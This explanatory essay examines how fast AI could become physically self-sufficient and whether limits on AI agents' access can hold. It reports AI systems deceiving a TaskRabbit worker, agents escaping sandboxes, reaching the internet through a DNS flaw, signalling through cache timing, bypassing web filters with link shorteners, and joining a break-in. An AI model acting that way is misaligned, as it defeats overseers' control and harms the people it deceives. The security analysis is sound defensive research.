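
### How quickly could robots multiply?

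Suppose that manufacturers make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output every year. Suppose also that an AI would need 100 million working robots to replace the people it depends on. If no robot ever wears out, the number working after n years is

10,000 × (2^n − 1).

This comes to about 82 million after 13 years and passes 100 million early in the next year, so the answer is about 13 years.

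If each robot lasts only a year, only those made in the last twelve months are working. That is about half of all the robots ever made, so reaching 100 million working robots takes one more doubling, for a total of about 14 years. If each robot lasts a week, only one fifty-second of a year's output is working at any moment, so manufacturers would have to make 5.2 billion robots a year to keep 100 million working. They would reach that rate in the 20th year, since 10,000 × 2^19 is about 5.2 billion.

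Durability seems at first to matter little. Cutting a robot's life from a year to a week adds only about six years, because a few doublings make up for an enormous amount of waste. If Lee's upper figure of a billion robots is right, each answer rises by only a little more than three years.

However, this calculation leaves out the cost of the robots. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts a week. An employer would spend $5.2 million a year to keep one robot at work, perhaps in place of a labourer who earns $40,000. No company would order a second batch, so output would never start doubling. This is Lee's real point about the robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. Short-lived robots would probably prevent growth unless they were very cheap or easy to mend.

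The calculation also depends on the robots being able to do the work, on mines and chip plants keeping up with them, and on nobody deciding to stop. At 60 kilograms each, 5.2 billion robots would weigh more than 300 million tonnes, about a sixth of the weight of steel the world makes in a year, though manufacturers could recycle much of the material. The calculation includes only all-purpose robots, but a real AI economy would also use lorries, cranes and fixed robotic arms, some of which already exist.

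Kokotajlo thinks robot production could start far above 10,000 a year. Car factories make millions of vehicles, and he believes that cars and robots need similar components and materials. A company with a superintelligent AI could therefore buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them. Besides humanoids, the converted factories would make mining robots, construction robots, autonomous vehicles and machine tools, so that each new factory helped to build the next. He told Rodriguez that the AI would learn to steer the robots very quickly, and that making enough of them would be harder.

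Kokotajlo is thinking of how countries converted civilian factories to make weapons in wartime. That precedent shows that conversion works but takes time. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its rate of one bomber an hour until 1944, even with the government paying and a war on. Musk's remark about Optimus also counts against Kokotajlo, because a car plant converted to make robots still can't build them if nobody makes the parts. Kokotajlo would answer that a superintelligence could solve such problems faster than Ford did. He may be right, but his timetable would then depend on someone building a superintelligence first.

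Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, tries to estimate the growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. The note assumes today's physical technology, plus cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies. It uses two methods to estimate how long such an economy would take to double its stock of robots and other machines.

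The first method compares a year's output with the physical capital used to make it, such as buildings and machines. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. If all of that output were new physical capital, the total would double in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which shortens the estimate to a year or less.

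The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But to double the robot population that fast, builders would have to put up new factories in weeks, at enormous expense. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Doing without human planners and engineers might then halve the cost and bring the estimate back to about a year.

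Forethought gives more weight to the first method, but that method has a weakness. American factories mostly make things like food, medicines and cars, rather than the materials and machines needed to build more factories. Power stations and mines also tie up far more capital than factories do for each dollar of yearly output, so a calculation that covered the whole supply chain would give a longer doubling time. The note gives the first doubling time as about a year in one place and as a few years in another. Still, it cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years, and the stock of robots most recently took six years to double. A few years is therefore not an outlandish guess for an economy in which machines do all the work.

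Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. From the record of other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on:

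3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6.

On this assumption, the 13 years in the example shrink to about six. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's reason for doubting that costs will fall so far. Chips became exponentially cheaper because engineers could keep shrinking them, but a machine that lifts real loads has to stay large and strong. Brooks thinks its price might fall to a quarter. Even if growth stopped speeding up at that point, after two halvings of cost, the robots would still reach 100 million in a little over six years.

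A better objection is that factories take time to build. After two halvings of cost, the stock of robots would have to double every three months, but a new factory now takes a year or two to build. If builders can't cut that to much below a year, the doubling time can't fall much below a year either, however cheap the robots are, and the answer goes back to about 13 years.

The magazine *Nautilus* makes a broader version of this objection in criticising *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines self-replicating robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. It points out that nobody can rapidly increase the output of one advanced product without also increasing the output of all its components. That means changing the whole world economy, which requires approving plans and moving heavy things. CERN, the European physics laboratory,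 spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. *Nautilus* expects a robot revolution to take decades at best. The objection is strong against forecasts of two or three years but weaker against longer ones, because the slowest steps in its examples are human ones, such as approving plans, and AI would take over some of them. Forethought accepts the point about components and warns that if one kind of equipment stayed expensive, it could hold back everything else.

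Kokotajlo and Forethought both use biology to estimate how fast a robot economy could possibly double. Kokotajlo notes that grass can double in a few weeks and algae in hours, and argues that physics must therefore allow a robot economy to do the same. Forethought prefers to compare with animals that have brains, such as fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which need about six weeks. These comparisons give a physical limit but very little guidance about growth this century. Grass only has to make more grass from air, water and sunlight, while a robot economy would also have to make complex equipment such as lithography machines.

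### Hiring people instead

Until there are enough robots, an AI could hire people for physical work, as Karnofsky suggested. Kokotajlo expects that a company with a superintelligence would at first pay millions of people, whom he calls "moist robots", to build its factories. They wouldn't need to know anything about construction, because the AI would watch through their phones and tell them which part goes where.

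In the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion, AI directs human workers, and Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. It supposes that better instructions would double each worker's output, better management would triple what firms got from their workers, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. The tripling is the least convincing of the three because it comes from comparing the best firms with the average, and the best firms often also have better machines and locations, which AI advice doesn't provide.

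Cotra and Lee agree that this stage could come well before full self-sufficiency, and Lee puts the gap at ten years or more. They disagree about how many people the AI would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee thinks the number would be far higher and at one point suggests tens of millions, mainly because the jobs are in so many different places. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole in one place and crawl under a floor in another, and if a mine in Chile needs a human for 1 percent of its work, that human has to be in Chile. A thousand people beside a data centre could not do these jobs, however well the AI instructed them.

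Lee also hopes that people would refuse to live with cameras on their heads and a machine giving instructions in their ears. Many already do something similar for a wage. Warehouse workers collect goods as a computerised voice directs them, and delivery riders follow an app all day. They might well refuse if they knew they were helping an AI get rid of people. But someone who replaces a pump on instructions from a maintenance company has no obvious way of knowing what the pump is for.

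AI systems have already gotten people to do small jobs for them. In 2023 OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, with assistance from researchers. It got a worker there to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, where staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves at Claude's request and charged by the hour. The shop lost money, and early in 2026 Cotra still listed running a profitable vending machine as something Claude Opus 4.5 could not do. In February 2026 RentAHuman opened, a website where AI agents can book people for errands. Early press reports described far more people offering to work than agents offering jobs.

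These cases show that an AI can give a stranger a task and that the stranger may well do it. That is far from employing the staff of a power station. A person also set up each of the first two experiments and could have ended it at any time. The practical difficulties of a large workforce, such as pay, training and absence, have hardly arisen yet.

How many people an AI needs may matter more than when it stops needing any. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers in many countries has to keep much of the world economy going, and a strike could cripple it. Cotra argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of willing or coerced people. Everyone else would then have lost their leverage over it, even though it would not yet be self-sufficient by her definition.

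Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have long kept power this way. Peasants fed kings and could in principle have starved them out, but they seldom did, because kings had soldiers and peasants had no easy way to act together.

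## Can access be kept limited, and what does that cost?

Whether an AI ever comes to control factories depends partly on whether people can keep its access limited from the start. Computer scientists have worked on limiting programs' access since the 1960s, when many users began to share one machine and needed protection from each other's programs. Their methods still work, and mathematical proofs support some of them. Limiting an AI agent's access is harder because much of the agent's usefulness comes from that access.

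### Rules from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight rules for designing secure systems. The best known is least privilege, which means granting only the access that a job requires. An accident or error then does less damage and is easier to investigate. If only three programs could open a leaked payroll file, investigators have only those three to check.

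Another rule is that nobody should have access unless someone has granted it. If an administrator leaves a file off a list of permitted files, a user who needs it will soon complain, but a file left off a list of forbidden files stays open and probably nobody notices. By this standard, Claude Code's automatic check is weak because it looks for dangerous actions and lets the rest through. A list of permitted actions would be safer, but it would stop the agent whenever a task needed something its user had not foreseen.

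Saltzer and Schroeder also advised keeping shared services to a minimum, because separate users can pass information through them. OpenAI's agents did this in the summer of 2026, when they left each other messages on an internal server. OpenAI had given agents access to the server so that they could install the software some tasks required.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim that their rules guaranteed security. They wrote that testers had found ways to gain unauthorised access in every general-purpose system they examined, and that nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws.

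### The confused deputy

A program can stay within its permissions and still do something its owner didn't want. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described a company that let its customers use a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

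Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and had no way to track whose authority it was using. He proposed attaching the authority to the request. The customer would supply a token that opened the output file, and the compiler would use only that token to write the output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

Much like the compiler, an agent under prompt injection uses its user's authority to act on a stranger's words. Developers can apply part of Hardy's remedy in the tools, for example by stopping the email tool from sending customer records outside the firm. The remedy is harder to apply inside the model, which receives both the user's instructions and the stranger's email as text and may follow either.

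An AI can also exploit a confused deputy. In the earlier shared-folder example, the payment program acts on the assistant's email because the password is correct. OpenAI's package server was similar. It had an internet connection that the agents lacked, though they needed a software flaw to use it.

### Can anyone calculate how far access will spread?

Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file. Checking the list of people who can read it now isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change that list, or the list of people who can change it, and so on.

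Computer scientists study such questions with an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. This one describes a small publisher:

| | Manuscript | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | none | own, read, write |
| Editor | own, read, write | read |
| AI agent | read, write | none |

Rules determine how the table can change. Suppose anyone who can read a file may let somebody else read it, provided both can write to some other file. The editor can read the contracts, and she and the agent can both write to the manuscript, so she can let the agent read the contracts without the agreement of the lawyer who owns them.

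This table has six cells and three possible rights in each, which makes 18 yes-or-no entries and 2^18 (262,144) possible tables. A computer can check every table that the rules allow. But if users can create new files and new users, the table can grow without limit, and the search may never end.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no method can determine in every case whether a given right could "leak", meaning appear in a cell that did not hold it before. They showed how to write rules that make the table imitate any computer program. The entries serve as the program's memory, each change to the table carries out one step, and the right leaks exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Therefore no procedure can tell, for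 every set of rules and every starting table, whether a right can leak. An exhaustive search will eventually find a leak if one is possible, but it may run forever if none is.

The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but people can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that a computer can always answer the question if each rule makes only one change to the table. Other researchers developed the take-grant model, which restricts the rules further. A "take" right over a program lets its holder acquire any right that program has, and a "grant" right lets its holder give that program any right the holder has. In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed that a computer can quickly work out who could obtain which rights. If everyone in the system can act, Alice can get the right to read a file whenever somebody already has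 that right and a chain of take and grant links connects the two, whichever way the links point.

The calculation assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates. That seems reasonable for a system full of AI agents, after about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though it once looked pessimistic for one with many separate users.

seL4, the core of an operating system, uses access rules based on a version of the take-grant model. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Ordinary operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so nobody is likely to prove the same about a whole office network. But a small, proven core can still confine a large, unproven program, such as an AI agent and its tools.

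The lesson for someone setting up an agent is to avoid features that let it add rows and columns to the table as it works, such as opening cloud accounts, creating credentials or starting further agents. An agent without those powers may be less convenient, but its operator has a much better chance of finding out what it could reach.

Any such proof holds only within its model. The publisher's table doesn't show whether somebody has pasted a password into the manuscript or whether the program enforcing the rules has a flaw. An access matrix also doesn't list loading times as a channel, though agents can use them to communicate. When OpenAI had agents test its own defences in September, they found a way to do this through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), one agent changed what was in the cache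 and another measured how long the data took to load.

### Why the limits slip

Most organisations get stuck before the mathematics matters, because least privilege requires someone to know what a job needs, and people often give agents jobs whose steps they can't predict. A payroll program needs the same few files every month. An agent told to "find out why the website is slow" may need the server's records, the source code, the database and an account with the hosting company, or only one of these. Its operator can grant all four at the start or approve requests as they come, which takes time and, as Anthropic found in its experiment, soon becomes a habit.

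The problem grows with the number of operators. If 10,000 firms each set up an agent and 99 percent of them limit its access correctly, 100 agents still have access that nobody meant them to have. Most of those mistakes would hurt only the firm that made them, but an agent that hacks well could use a single one to break into other firms' systems.

With an open-weight model, even the developer has no influence over how much access the model gets, and whoever runs it may want to give it a lot. A licence can forbid some uses, but a criminal will ignore it. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only months, so any limit that depends on the developer is temporary for a given level of skill. The remaining limit is the security of the systems an intruder would want to enter.

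### Talking people into it

An AI may still talk people out of a sensible limit they have set. In June 2026, researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford tested AI systems against expert persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that the AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

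The donations make this stronger evidence than a questionnaire would be, because the donors gave up something they could have kept. But as Narayanan and Kapoor said of earlier experiments, people often give to charity anyway. A system administrator has more reason to resist an AI that asks for a password. She has been told to refuse, can ask a colleague, and may lose her job if she hands it over. The study weakens the assumption that AI can't be more persuasive than trained humans, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about getting people to act *against their own interests*, because a donor may be glad to have given.

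There is a little direct evidence about access. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 used invented identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and he refused. One refusal is weak evidence of how other maintainers would respond. In Anthropic's experiment with a disguised dangerous command, 86.4 percent of the testers approved it without any persuasion. An agent seeking more access may therefore do better to send a routine request late in the workday than to make a persuasive argument.

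Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a remedy that banks use for safe-deposit boxes: require two keys and give them to different people. Suppose an AI could talk one employee in a thousand into granting access. If it needs two employees and their decisions are independent, the chance falls to one in a million. The same rule does far less against inattention. If each of two reviewers approves 86.4 percent of dangerous requests, both approve

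0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.75,

or about three quarters of them. In practice the second reviewer may also trust the first one's judgement, which makes the true figure worse. So two keys are worth having for rare and serious decisions, and nearly useless for the hundredth request of the day.

### Apollo's recommendations

Apollo Research's playbook, by Stix and colleagues, gives organisations a procedure they can follow now to address these concerns. It starts with where the AI will work and what for. The organisation should decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research itself. It should also work out whether a failure could spread to connected systems, and have people attack the arrangement to test it.

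The organisation then asks, for each access channel, whether the task needs it, lists every action the channel would allow, and uses permissions to rule out the dangerous ones, following the principle of least privilege. If managers want to loosen human oversight, they should weigh the risk against the benefit.

A water company might want an agent to answer questions about bills. The job requires read access to customer accounts and a way to send replies, but not a connection to the network that runs the pumps. The company loses nothing by removing that connection, so limiting access is easy here, though it isn't in every case.

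Limiting access gets harder when the company wants the agent to investigate leaks, because the agent then needs data from the pumps. It is also impractical to list every action that a channel enables when the channel is a web browser or a tool that runs code. A complete list would have to include "anything the agent can work out how to do", which depends on how capable the model is. This part of the procedure therefore brings back the uncertainty about capabilities that focusing on access was supposed to avoid.

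Stix and colleagues don't expect permissions to be enough on their own. They also recommend testing before deployment, close monitoring by people and AI, written policies on which deployments are acceptable, and emergency plans that are quick to carry out. These safeguards would have to be maintained and paid for permanently.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to mention loss of control, but the main laws barely address what access an AI may have. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Signing the code is optional, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Stix and colleagues note, the code counts loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. It lists a model's access to tools and physical systems, including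 critical infrastructure, as something companies should consider, but it doesn't forbid any particular connection.

California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the risk of a model evading oversight while the company itself is using it. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The break-in might qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is open to dispute.

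A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would define loss of control much more broadly, to include any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. That definition covers OpenAI's agents in July, but also a lot of ordinary faulty software. Stix and colleagues suggest grading the events instead. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" one ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face incident looks like a deviation on this scale. Lawmakers could then require a report for small events and much more for large ones, although a large event may look exactly like a small one at first.

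Courts may act before legislators do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI has also given four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, access to its internal models and systems so they can assess its safeguards. It did so partly to meet its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House.

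### What OpenAI stopped, and what it restarted

OpenAI's response to the break-ins is the best available evidence of what a developer gives up by limiting access. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the latest models the company planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the largest planned runs remained on hold after that.

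The second interruption came on 20 September, when a research model used a misconfigured DNS service (the internet's address book) to get limited access to the live internet. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, along with other internal work in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

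One restriction outlasted the pause. OpenAI's frontier models can no longer use the live internet while they train, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. They work in an "offline world" of stored web pages, where they still have browsers and programming tools. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI says it is stricter in training than with customers because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

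Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. They found unknown software flaws, escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found. It says the agents found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the company's monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or visible to the monitors.

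One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so users still had the flaw. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

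It is hard to tell from this whether the defences are catching up, because a company can count the holes it has closed but not the ones that remain. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, limit and stop them. They point out that there is no agreed measure of either.

### The price so far

The two pauses lasted a total of 25 days, under 7 percent of a year, and neither stopped everything. OpenAI nonetheless speaks of "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring is an ongoing expense. It uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, so for every $1 million OpenAI spends on running those models, it would spend roughly another $200,000 on monitoring them. That is a lot of money but not prohibitive for a company in a race, particularly if its rivals have to pay it too.

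The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are supposed to pause the activity. A newer "control room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the whole sequence could take a little over an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed up to 13 hours to get from their first live machine at Hugging Face to administrator access. But it would have been too slow for the model in Booz Allen's test plant, which went from the edge of the network to the machinery's control zone in 16 minutes.

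A stricter form of isolation would be to cut data centres off physically from the internet. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that this would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in the same article, said that sandboxing models is harder than the public thinks but solvable.

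Restricting access also limits what models learn. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers complicated web research difficult to simulate faithfully offline. A stored page doesn't change when an agent fills in a form, and a model that has practised only on stored pages may do worse on real ones. It might also behave less safely, since it would have had no practice in leaving real websites alone.

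Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some of this burden itself. In October it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations after finding more cases in which Claude had exceeded its limits on real websites. Some models had used link-shortening services to get past restrictions in their web tools. This is close to Hardy's problem, because the tool opened a page for the agent that it would have refused if given the page's own address. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the restriction lasts until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but the company already knew about those.

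In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The idea comes from aviation and nuclear power, where operators must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI concedes that the same rigour will be hard to reach for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. If such documents became compulsory, a company without them would have to pause, whether or not it was willing to fall behind its competitors.

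Restrictions are tightest during training, when giving a model access to the live internet earns the company nothing directly, and they loosen once the model is useful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a policy that keeps training offline but lets employees connect a model in internal use to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point, and says it then relies more on the model's alignment, safeguards in the surrounding system and live monitoring.
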